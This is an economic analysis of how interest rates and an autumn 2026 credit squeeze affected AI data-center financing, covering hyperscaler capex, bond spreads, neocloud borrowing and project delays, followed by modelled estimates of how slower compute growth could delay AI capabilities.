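Apollo chief economist Torsten Slok argues in the firm's *AI Boom* (October 2025) that rising share prices at the largest technology companies ultimately financed the data centers, so the policy rate had little influence on that spending. He says companies decide how much to invest based on broader financial conditions, of which the policy rate is only one. He adds that corporate capex outside AI was barely growing.

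High share prices helped the hyperscalers only indirectly, since they weren't selling shares to buy chips. Alphabet spent $61.5 billion buying back its own stock in 2023, nearly twice its capex. A high share price lets a company pay staff partly in stock, which saved Alphabet some cash on the $22.5 billion of share-based pay it recorded that year. It also makes shareholders less likely to object to a large budget. Meta fits this explanation well, since it cut capex after its shares fell and raised it again after they recovered.

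Share prices and capex may also have risen together because people expected AI to be profitable. Slok himself gives this reason in Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers* and in *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles* (2026), where he writes that investors and hyperscalers expected returns above the higher cost of capital. If share prices drive spending, a stock market fall would lead to cuts even at companies whose managers still expected AI to be profitable, whereas if expected profits drive it, those managers would keep building for as long as they could pay. Share prices and optimism about AI rose together after 2022, so this period can't show which of them drove spending.

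By May 2026 Slok was making a stronger claim, writing in Apollo's *Fed Fighting FOMO* (2026) that "it doesn't matter what the Fed does" because hyperscalers are afraid of missing out. Housing and car sales were slowing as interest rates rose, but analysts kept raising their forecasts for 2027 capex. He saw no sign that the market expected a slowdown in AI spending the next year.

The forecasts that DoubleLine gives for the four companies and Oracle have capex growth slowing from 84.7% in 2026 to 27.5% in 2027 and 7.4% in 2028, though they don't show whether the cost of money is the reason for the slowdown.

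### Why rising capex doesn't show that rates had no effect

Measuring the effect of the rate increases requires an estimate of how much the companies would have spent without them. Economists can't infer this from actual spending alone, because ChatGPT gave the companies a reason to spend more while rates were rising.

A simple model shows how misleading the raw figures can be. In *The Transmission of US Monetary Policy Shocks* (2022), a business that can borrow freely keeps adding capital until the last unit earns just enough to repay the loan with interest:

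α × k^(α − 1) = 1 + r

Here k is the amount of capital, r is the interest rate, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly returns fall as the business adds more capital. To represent the arrival of ChatGPT, we can multiply the left side by a factor A for how productive the capital is. Solving for k then gives:

k = (α × A / (1 + r))^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose α is one-third, the interest rate rises from 1% to 6%, and AI makes capital 10% more productive. The business then wants about 7% more capital than before. Without the rate rise, it would have wanted 15% more, so the higher rate cut the growth by about half, but someone who saw only the 7% increase couldn't tell. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that capital lasts for a single period, which suits chips better than buildings. AI may have raised expected returns by far more than 10%, which would make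 the effect of interest rates even harder to see.

The months before ChatGPT's launch don't show much about how higher interest rates affected AI spending. By the end of November 2022, the Federal Reserve had raised rates by 3.75 of the eventual 5.25 percentage points, but it had started only eight months earlier. Companies had ordered much of the equipment they bought in 2022 before borrowing costs rose, so a fall in new orders would have reduced spending mostly in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed their plans.

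Comparing data centers with offices doesn't isolate the effect of higher interest rates either. Remote work reduced demand for offices while ChatGPT increased demand for data centers, so the gap between them would have widened even if the Federal Reserve had not raised rates.

By 2026 AI spending was also helping to push interest rates up. Slok describes two ways this happens in his paper for the European Central Bank. Data center construction adds to demand for energy, materials and skilled workers, which raises inflation and discourages the Federal Reserve from cutting its rate. The hyperscalers' bond sales also compete for investors' money, which raises yields, particularly on bonds lasting two to seven years. If AI spending raises interest rates, the two can rise together even when higher rates discourage some projects. This weakens the evidence in Slok's May note, which relies on capex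 forecasts rising alongside interest rates.

Economists try to get around such problems by studying monetary policy shocks, which are changes in interest rates that investors didn't expect. A company's investment plans are unlikely to have caused these surprises, so changes in investment afterward are better evidence of how interest rates affect it. *The Transmission of US Monetary Policy Shocks* uses this method to test whether firms' investment responds differently depending on bank leverage, roughly how much the business relies on borrowed money. The evidence is weak, because only two of the four estimates pass even a lenient test of statistical significance. The study also doesn't examine technology firms separately, so it doesn't provide the missing estimate for data centers.

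Companies with plenty of cash and a strong reason to build kept investing in AI despite a five-point rise in the policy rate, so a rise of that size is not enough by itself to stop AI investment. It is unclear from this period whether they would have built much more at lower rates.

### Cash then, debt now

This result may not apply to later years, mainly because the hyperscalers barely needed to borrow. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) argues that they funded their investment from cash flow, which is relatively cheap and depends less on market interest rates. Once investment exceeds cash flow, a company has to sell bonds, and each new project must earn enough to cover the bond yield. Spending that seemed unaffected by interest rates before 2026 might therefore respond to them afterward.

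Alphabet depended little on credit. Its 2023 capex was only 32% of its operating cash flow. At the end of 2024 it held $95.7 billion in cash and securities and owed $10.9 billion of long-term debt, so higher interest rates would eventually add much more to its interest income than to its interest costs. Amazon (2026) reported that its cash interest payments on debt fell from $2.6 billion in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2025, although these figures exclude some of the interest on projects under construction.

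Even with cash on hand, the hyperscalers may still have been somewhat sensitive to interest rates. A careful manager should require a higher return from a data center when Treasury bills pay 5% than when they pay nothing. But managers may treat money they already have as cheaper than money they have to raise. Amazon's cuts after its cash shortage in 2022 are consistent with that, though its excess of warehouses would also explain them.

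Companies that did have debt were partly protected from higher rates if they had borrowed early. In Apollo's *A Missed Opportunity* (2026), Slok notes that many firms had locked in very low fixed rates during the pandemic, and that corporate net interest payments had fallen to 0.4% of GDP. He expects this protection to fade as the old debt comes due, and concludes that the effect of higher rates "was delayed rather than switched off." That is hard to reconcile with his claim in May that the Federal Reserve doesn't matter for data centers, unless AI companies are a lasting exception. In his September note, he names heavily indebted software companies as the most exposed.

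The hyperscalers began borrowing more in 2025, before their cash flow had run out. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during the year, and Meta's doubled to $58.7 billion. Alphabet's operating cash flow still exceeded its capex by $73 billion, and Meta had $43.6 billion of free cash flow. Both companies could have built as much that year without new debt by paying less to shareholders or drawing on their savings. Amazon had less room to do this, as its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion.

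Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to roughly 3% a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). An increase in borrowing costs would then affect much more debt than it did in 2022.

### The bond market in late 2025

Large AI-focused technology companies sold $75 billion of investment-grade bonds in the United States in September and October 2025, compared with an average of $32 billion a year from 2015 to 2024 (CNA, 2025). Investors reacted to the new borrowing within weeks, and the average spread on hyperscalers' bonds rose from 0.5 percentage points in September to 0.78 points in November, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025).

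The increase was small compared with the companies' budgets. An extra 0.28 percentage points of interest on the $30 billion of bonds that Meta sold in October would cost $84 million a year, about 0.1% of its 2025 capex. Weaker borrowers faced a larger change. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose from less than 3.5% of the insured amount at the start of October to about 5%, after CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because of data center delays. An index of Oracle's bonds lost almost 5% from mid-September, while high-grade technology bonds in general lost about 1%.

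The Federal Reserve was cutting its rate during those weeks, so monetary policy probably did not widen the spreads. Investors had more bonds to absorb and were less sure that the spending would pay off. Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said investors had realized that public markets would have to finance the AI boom. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, thought the fall in bond prices was healthy because it showed investors were still charging for risk.

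The wider spreads don't seem to have restrained the strongest companies. In November 2025, The Irish Times expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend more than $400 billion on data centers in 2026, and by autumn 2026 their total capex was on track for about $740 billion. But when the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were spending more than their operations brought in. That rate increase is therefore a better test of Econbrowser's argument than the increases in 2022 and 2023.

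## The AI credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Borrowing for AI became harder in autumn 2026, especially for neoclouds and data center developers. By early December, the spread on bonds for data center projects had typically risen by more than a percentage point, while spreads for the largest technology companies had barely changed. Some projects also ran late, but most of the known delays began with a power shortage.

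### From tired investors to a selloff

Investors showed signs of tiring of AI debt as early as April, after about $300 billion of borrowing. Bloomberg reported that orders for a Meta bond sale of up to $25 billion peaked at $96 billion, compared with $125 billion for a $30 billion sale the previous October. Orders were still almost four times the amount on offer, but investors in data centers were asking for more protection, such as early repayment of part of the debt, a cap on construction costs or a backstop from Google.

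New AI debt peaked at $113 billion in June and fell to $23 billion by September. SBS's *'빚투 폭증' 우려에 9월 AI 관련 부채조달액 절반 뚝* attributes the figures to Morgan Stanley's count of public and private deals, which the Financial Times reported on October 12. Two large deals in June make the fall look steeper. Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale and Anthropic's $34.5 billion of chip loans would account for more than half of that month's total if Morgan Stanley counted them in full.

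Large technology companies sold about $306 billion of investment-grade bonds in the United States from January to August but none in September, according to udn's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*. They probably chose to wait, since weaker borrowers could still raise money that month. CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible debt, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor rated just below investment grade, sold bonds at yields of 8.6% to 9.75%, as CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US credit market* reports.

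Government bond yields were rising too. The ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.30% in early October, its highest level since 2002, according to AFP's *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026). The article attributes the rise to inflation from the war against Iran as well as AI borrowing. The Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate in September, reportedly to 3.75–4.00%. That was only a quarter point above the rate at the end of 2025, so it explains little of the squeeze on AI borrowers.

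In September, Oracle sent a force-majeure notice about a large data center in New Mexico that was having trouble getting power. Companies use such notices to claim relief from a contract because of events outside their control. Oracle wanted to defer payments if the site opened late, according to Bloomberg. The notice put more pressure on an $18 billion loan for the project, udn reports.

The notice worried lenders to other data centers, because they rely on rent that starts only when a building is ready. One hedge fund turned down a deal after learning that the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Lawyers told Bloomberg about other contracts that let customers leave after a 180-day delay.

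CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in the week to October 16. Its co-founder had said the company was looking for ways to borrow in the investment-grade market, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026) reports that the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose above 10% of the insured amount that month. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, scrapped its stock market listing, and shares in Elice, a Korean neocloud, fell more than 30% after their debut.

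By late October, the highest-rated data center bonds yielded close to 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year, according to Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell, quoted by Bloomberg. Higher government bond yields may explain about half of that rise, since the ten-year Treasury yield was about one percentage point above its 2025 average. Bloomberg also counted at least 18 data center financings with double-digit yields, all in the riskier bond and loan markets. Some of these were older debts whose yields had risen because their prices had fallen. Those yields show what investors would want for a new loan, but they don't raise the interest the borrower already pays.

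The selloff reached larger companies at the end of the month. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on October 29, their worst day on record, after it reported negative free cash flow. The next day, the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, which means it might lower Meta's rating. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reports that S&P expected Meta's free cash flow to total minus $132 billion over 2026 to 2028. S&P left the rating at AA−, which is still very strong, and Meta disagreed with S&P's assessment.

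The wider stock market fell moderately, while shares in AI infrastructure companies fell much further. By November 19, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In early November, CoreWeave's shares were 63% below their high for the year and Oracle's were 55% below theirs.

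Conditions eased slightly after that. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.08% on December 3, according to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026), a German investor article, and Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. But weaker borrowers' debt had not recovered. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* (December 2) gives the change in spreads over the previous three months.

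| Borrower | Median rise in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

### Who could still raise money

The largest companies raised enormous sums during the squeeze. The next table compares what they raised with what OpenAI, Oracle and the neoclouds could get.

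| Borrower | Money raised or sought | Terms | Main setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $11–15 billion by mid-November | Valuation of $1.25 trillion | Cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion |
| Anthropic | $117.6 billion | $83 a share, above the planned range | Valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below early hopes of $2 trillion |
| Oracle | $20 billion | About half shares and half debt | Much wider spreads and a 55% fall in its shares |
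| Hyperscalers | Microsoft raised $25 billion in bonds, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion of shares | Spreads almost unchanged | S&P's negative outlook on Meta |
| Neoclouds | Volta sought a $5 billion loan | Yield above 11% | Canceled or weak stock market listings |

OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It raised $11 billion in the first part of the round, according to El Destape's *El gigante detrás de ChatGPT cerró un acuerdo multimillonario*, while Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites CNBC's figure of $15 billion. OpenAI later gave investors more time to join because demand was weak, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which cites the Financial Times. It also postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

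Even so, $1.25 trillion was 47% more than OpenAI's valuation in March. The $10 billion cut from its target was slightly less than its third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion before share-based pay. OpenAI could probably cover a gap of that size for a while, since investors had committed $122 billion in March, but it will have a much bigger problem if it can't list in 2027 either.

Investors preferred Anthropic to OpenAI. Including share-based pay, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, potential buyers considered valuations of only $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, but demand recovered and its shares sold at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

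Anthropic (2026) reported the final amounts on November 20. It received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google. The total of $117.6 billion is higher than the $107.3 billion first reported, mainly because the banks that ran the offering used their option to buy more shares. About 22% of the total came from companies in the AI supply chain, some of which will get part of it back when Anthropic buys computing power.

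Anthropic needs the money because it has committed to pay about $895.4 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Only about $70 billion of that was due within twelve months. The money it raised would cover that with $48 billion to spare, but is only 13% of the total commitment. Anthropic can probably get through a bad year in the markets, but after that it will need fast-growing revenue or more investors.

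Oracle's funding matters to OpenAI because the two companies plan to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centers in addition to their first campus, in Abilene, Texas. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle made this claim on November 20. Oracle had a strong incentive to reassure investors, and the funding it counted includes "vendor financing," or credit from its suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* puts Oracle's debt at $125.3 billion and its cash and securities at $37.1 billion. If Oracle's claim is true, it bore the higher cost of capital itself and OpenAI's sites went ahead.

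S&P's forecasts suggest that Meta could also keep building. Meta's planned share sales of $95 billion would cover 72% of the cash shortfall that S&P expected through 2028. After several weeks of market turmoil, S&P still expected Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

CoreWeave had fewer choices, but it could still borrow. Its unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5% in December, and it planned to avoid more unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027. It expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which would be secured by Nvidia chips and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. If CoreWeave gets that loan, it can keep buying chips even while its unsecured bonds trade at distressed prices.

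### High prices and full lenders

The squeeze involved both higher borrowing costs and credit rationing, with higher costs having the wider effect. The clearest signs of rationing came from banks and insurers, which hold much of the long-term debt for data centers.

A rate of 17.5% is high enough to stop a project by itself. Suppose the owner of the $50 billion example campus still financed the buildings at 6% but paid 17.5% for its $35 billion of chips. The yearly charge for the chips would be $11.1 billion, and the campus would lose about $0.9 billion a year. At 7.25%, the middle of the range CoreWeave expected for its secured loan, the charge would be $8.6 billion and the campus would make $1.6 billion a year.

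The rise in top-rated yields from 5% to 7% was much easier to bear. It would add about $0.2 billion a year to the cost of the campus's $15 billion of buildings, or less than 2% of its rent. Campbell said that issuing these bonds would become significantly harder as borrowing costs approached 8%, so in October the best developers could still absorb some further increase.

The data center developer QTS ran into both problems, even though it belongs to the investment firm Blackstone and has more reliable tenants than most neoclouds. In late October it tried to borrow $800 million from private investors, but by mid-November it had raised only about $300 million. Freedom Bunker, which reposts strongly bearish market commentary, cites Bloomberg as saying that some investors wanted a higher yield than Blackstone would pay, while others couldn't buy more because they already held too much QTS debt.

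Blackstone had a reason to refuse a higher yield for QTS, because it borrows often through many companies and investors could then have demanded more from the others. Since Blackstone never offered the higher yield, QTS isn't a clear case of rationing. But $800 million was only 0.4% of the previous year's investment-grade private placements, so the market was large enough for the loan, and the buyers who knew QTS best had already bought enough.

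The failed sale did not stop any known construction. QTS wanted the $800 million to repay an existing bank loan, and that loan stayed in place. The banks lost a chance to get their money back and lend it to another developer, so the failed sale may hurt some other project instead. The large European bank that was near its limit for the sector had the same problem.

Guarantees from strong companies didn't remove these limits. The banks hesitated over Broadcom's $63 billion financing, which delayed it and probably raised its price, but they didn't refuse it. Carlyle, a large investment firm, did pass on several recent deals to avoid holding too much of one kind of debt, and its rival KKR avoided data centers in remote places because they would be hard to reuse.

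According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs called market saturation the main constraint on AI debt and gave less weight to the cost of capital. The two are hard to separate, because when one insurer reaches its limit, the borrower has to find a less willing lender, who charges more. Borrowers such as Volta face yields above 11% partly because cheaper lenders are full. Nebius's chief executive had said his business wouldn't work at 10 to 12%, so for many neoclouds a price that high has nearly the same effect as a refusal.

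### Which projects were late, and why

At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to figures from the research firm RegLayer cited in the Hindustan Times article *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. The count is weak evidence about financing because it doesn't separate the causes. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict data centers during the year. Many announced projects were doubtful from the start, and analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American capacity credible.

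Individual projects are more informative.

| Project | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, Wyoming | Crusoe paused its plan by June | Failure to win customers |
| Nscale, Essex, England | Microsoft withdrew | No grid power expected until the 2030s |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Oracle warned of a possible delay | Power supply |
| Edged Compute, Chicago | Opening moved to 2028 | Delays in power transmission |
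| Cipher, Texas | Cipher renegotiated its delivery terms | Not stated, but the changes require new capital |
| Nscale, West Virginia | Anthropic may be able to cancel | Possible failure to raise money or deliver on time |

The Crusoe case, from Collins (2026), *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, happened before the squeeze. A developer that can't find a tenant usually can't find a lender either. The Telegraph gave no specific reason for Microsoft's withdrawal from the Essex site, but Nscale blamed the grid. Oracle said it was keeping to its original schedule in New Mexico.

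Power delays can cause financing problems. After Edged Compute's opening slipped, S&P lowered the rating on its bonds, which makes further borrowing more expensive. Cipher agreed to cover roughly the first €310 million of extra costs at its Texas site, and the changes required about €650 million of new capital, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft rompe con Nscale*. Late projects therefore needed more money in autumn 2026, when money was harder to get. If one of them fails, it may be impossible to tell whether the power delay or the financing was the cause.

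This risk is widespread because much of the debt depends on unfinished buildings. Barclays examined 27 data center bonds and found that only two had fully operating sites, according to Freedom Bunker.

Nscale's planned data center in West Virginia is the best candidate for a project that could fail for lack of money. iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a $45 billion contract for it but may cancel if Nscale can't fund construction or misses its deadline. Investors had already resisted the $30 billion valuation Nscale wanted for its listing. But in October failure was still only a risk, and nobody had reported that the site was ready to build and lacked only money.

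Chip deliveries show the same pattern. Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors in warehouses because it lacked the power and other equipment to run them, according to a Business Insider story cited in The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. Oracle expected to receive Nvidia's newest systems on time for its next Texas campus. Neither case suggests that a buyer canceled chips for lack of credit, but companies have little reason to announce such cancellations.

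Connecting a delayed training run to the squeeze is harder still. The Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, was nearly complete in November. When Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long over training and deployment as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. Anthropic also had more than $100 billion of new money, so a late model from the company could reflect a safety decision rather than a shortage of funds.

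These cases cover only the first weeks of the squeeze. A developer that failed to get a loan in October 2026 might have opened its building in 2028, so the lost capacity would not appear in current figures. Capacity for 2027 looks much safer. SemiAnalysis expected companies outside China to add 51 gigawatts that year, about twice as much as in 2026, and three-quarters of it was already under construction. Even if none of the rest were built, the addition would be about 38 gigawatts, roughly 50% more than in 2026. Some of the buildings under construction could still run late or lack the money for chips.

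### How the three views fared

Evidence from the largest companies supports the view that physical supply sets the pace of frontier AI. These companies could borrow at almost the same spreads as before, and Amazon had chips that it couldn't plug in. But the view also implies that outside investors will fund good projects, and a developer as strong as QTS couldn't borrow $800 million on terms it would accept.

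Suppliers were also providing more of the money, which counts against this view unless they were mainly competing with one another for customers. They bought shares in Anthropic and extended credit to Oracle. Nvidia had preliminary agreements with six large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing and could choose to guarantee up to $125 billion of that, according to Asianet Newsable.

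Lenders reached their limits for particular companies long before the bond market ran out of money, and guarantees gave borrowers only partial relief. The view that investors cannot fund the planned growth was right about these constraints. Even so, between late October and November 20, Broadcom, SpaceX, Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic still announced financing worth about $266 billion, including some loans that will be paid out over time.

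Similar warnings had proved premature a year earlier. In November 2025, one investment firm expected net borrowing of $100 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *Jitters over AI spending set to grow*. The hyperscalers alone had sold $279 billion of bonds by early December 2026, though that figure doesn't subtract the debt they repaid. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) concluded after the November elections that funding could slow but probably wouldn't stop. Credit markets will face a harder test in 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion, according to AFP.

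The squeeze fits the consolidation view best. Investors distinguished sharply between data centers by tenant. Over three months, the spread rose by 0.61 points on bonds for a data center leased to Amazon and by 2.90 points on bonds for one leased to CoreWeave. A developer with a hyperscaler as its tenant can therefore outbid a similar developer without one. Some industry executives expected the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten, according to iNews24.

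Consolidation had barely begun by early December. No frontier lab had failed, and the stronger companies had not bought much of their rivals' equipment. OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion despite having 1.2 billion weekly users, which complicates the idea that a credit shock mostly hurts small companies.

Nscale's West Virginia site could help show whether the credit squeeze slows frontier AI. If Nscale can't pay for the site, Anthropic has enough cash to look for another supplier. If it finds one, the squeeze will have changed who builds the data center. If no other supplier has power and chips available in time, Anthropic will have less computing power than it planned, and the squeeze will have slowed a frontier lab.

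## How much a cut in investment would delay AI capabilities

By early December 2026 the credit squeeze had not visibly reduced the supply of computing power. If it does, the effect on AI will depend on how much more slowly the stock of chips grows and whether better algorithms can make up the difference. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might depart from its current trend before 2030. Forecasters who have modeled slower growth in compute estimate delays ranging from a few months to seven years.

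### The chips already bought

A spending cut reduces purchases of new chips, but the old ones keep running. Suppose companies have doubled their chip spending every year and each chip lasts five years. If they bought 16 units last year, they bought 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the years before, and the fleet totals 31. If they then hold spending flat, they add 16 units next year and retire the oldest one, so the fleet grows by 48%, to 46, when it would have doubled on the old trend. If they halve spending instead, the fleet still grows by 23%.

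| Year after the cut | Fleet growth if spending freezes | Fleet growth if spending halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 23% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | −17% |

With halved spending, the fleet shrinks in the fifth year because the large purchases from the last year of the boom wear out together.

The table measures chips by cost, but newer chips do more computing per dollar. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the fleet's computing power still grows by 79% in the first year if spending is held flat and by 39% if it is halved, compared with 160% on the old trend.

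Annual doubling of spending is a round number, but it is not far from recent growth. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would rise 70% in its next fiscal year and said demand was growing by 100% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If spending had been growing by 70% a year before the freeze, the fleet would grow by 39% in the first year instead of 48%.

The assumption about how chips wear out matters more. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and economic growth feed each other, has the fleet losing about 30% of its computing power every year through breakdowns and obsolescence:

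change in stock = new computing power − 0.3 × existing stock

The fleet grows 35% after a freeze and only 2.5% after a halving if this rule is applied in yearly steps to the doubling example. The existing fleet therefore protects AI progress from a deep cut only if old chips stay useful, as rental prices in 2026 suggested they could.

A smaller budget may also buy more than its size suggests. In *GATE*, companies that expand quickly pay more for each unit because they run into shortages of factories and equipment:

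cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock, H is computing power per dollar, I is what the new chips would cost without shortages, and a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If χ is 3, a is 1, and companies have been buying as much computing power each year as they already own, halving their budget reduces what they buy by 35%. The reduction is less than half because they give up the most expensive orders first. This wouldn't apply to a company that has signed contracts at fixed prices.

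### From slower growth to a later model

If the computing power behind frontier models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. A 1,000-fold gain then takes:

ln 1,000 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 2.6 years

The next table shows how long the same gain takes if growth slows. Halving growth here means halving the logarithm of the growth factor, so fivefold growth becomes about 2.2-fold.

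| Scenario | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 2.6 | |
| Compute stops growing for one year | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Compute growth halves | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 5.1 | 2.6 |

These examples use round growth rates for illustration, and the entries don't add up exactly because of rounding. A one-year freeze in compute delays AI capabilities by only 0.6 years because algorithms keep improving during the freeze.

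A one-year freeze in spending would cause a shorter delay than that. In the chip example, the fleet's computing power would grow 1.8-fold instead of 2.6-fold. If algorithms still improved threefold, the shortfall would equal about two months of progress. The delay would grow to about four months even if spending started doubling again after the freeze, because every later purchase would be half as large as it would have been without the freeze.

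All these figures depend on how fast algorithms improve. If a shortage of compute also slows the research that improves them, halving compute growth delays capabilities by 2.6 years in the table instead of 1.1. The published models differ mainly on this point.

### If research depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers' progress depends on how many experiments they can run. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organization METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast rests on two equations:

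Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute used for training and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate.

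Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant rates since 2018 or 2019. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, the equations then give a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, which matches the last row of the table. In a version that also counts human researchers, whose numbers keep growing, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45%.

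Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The rule implies that plotting their time horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models whose compute was split inefficiently between size and training data. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

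The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, models would handle one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as they may have for the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

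The paper's dates are now outdated. It assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025. By December 2025 the more recent doubling time was about four months, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research. When the paper came out in November 2025, its 2029 milestone was five to seven doublings away. At four months each, those doublings would end between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, around the time OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

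The faster trend may not last. One of the forecasters attributes it to labs rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Labs can't keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. If the time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, the projected delays become long again. Using a four-month doubling time instead of the long-run trend moved the same forecaster's date for full automation of coding from 2034 to 2030. The choice of trend can therefore shift a forecast by as much as the compute slowdown does.

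A credit shock in late 2026 would slow compute mainly from 2028, as in the paper, because most of the capacity expected for 2027 was already under construction.

### If AI does more of the research

The rule breaks down if AI systems can replace enough of the research work to speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, includes this possibility in its equation for algorithmic efficiency, S:

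dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research depends on labor and on compute. When f rises from zero to one-half, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. Better models raise f, which speeds up research and leads to still better models.

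In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how readily better models automate more tasks. But compute growth is an input to the note's analysis, so the result doesn't show that cutting compute would be harmless.

The model's exponents make research depend heavily on compute, which accounts for 65 to 88% of their total. If the exponents add up to 1, halving a lab's compute immediately slows algorithmic progress by 36 to 46%. Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers instead uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which gives labor 67% of the weight. On the same assumption, halving compute then slows algorithmic progress by only about 20%.

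The AI Futures Project model distinguishes between coding and research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly replace compute. Under the median assumptions in the 2025 version, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster instead, and a lab could keep accelerating after its supply of chips stopped growing.

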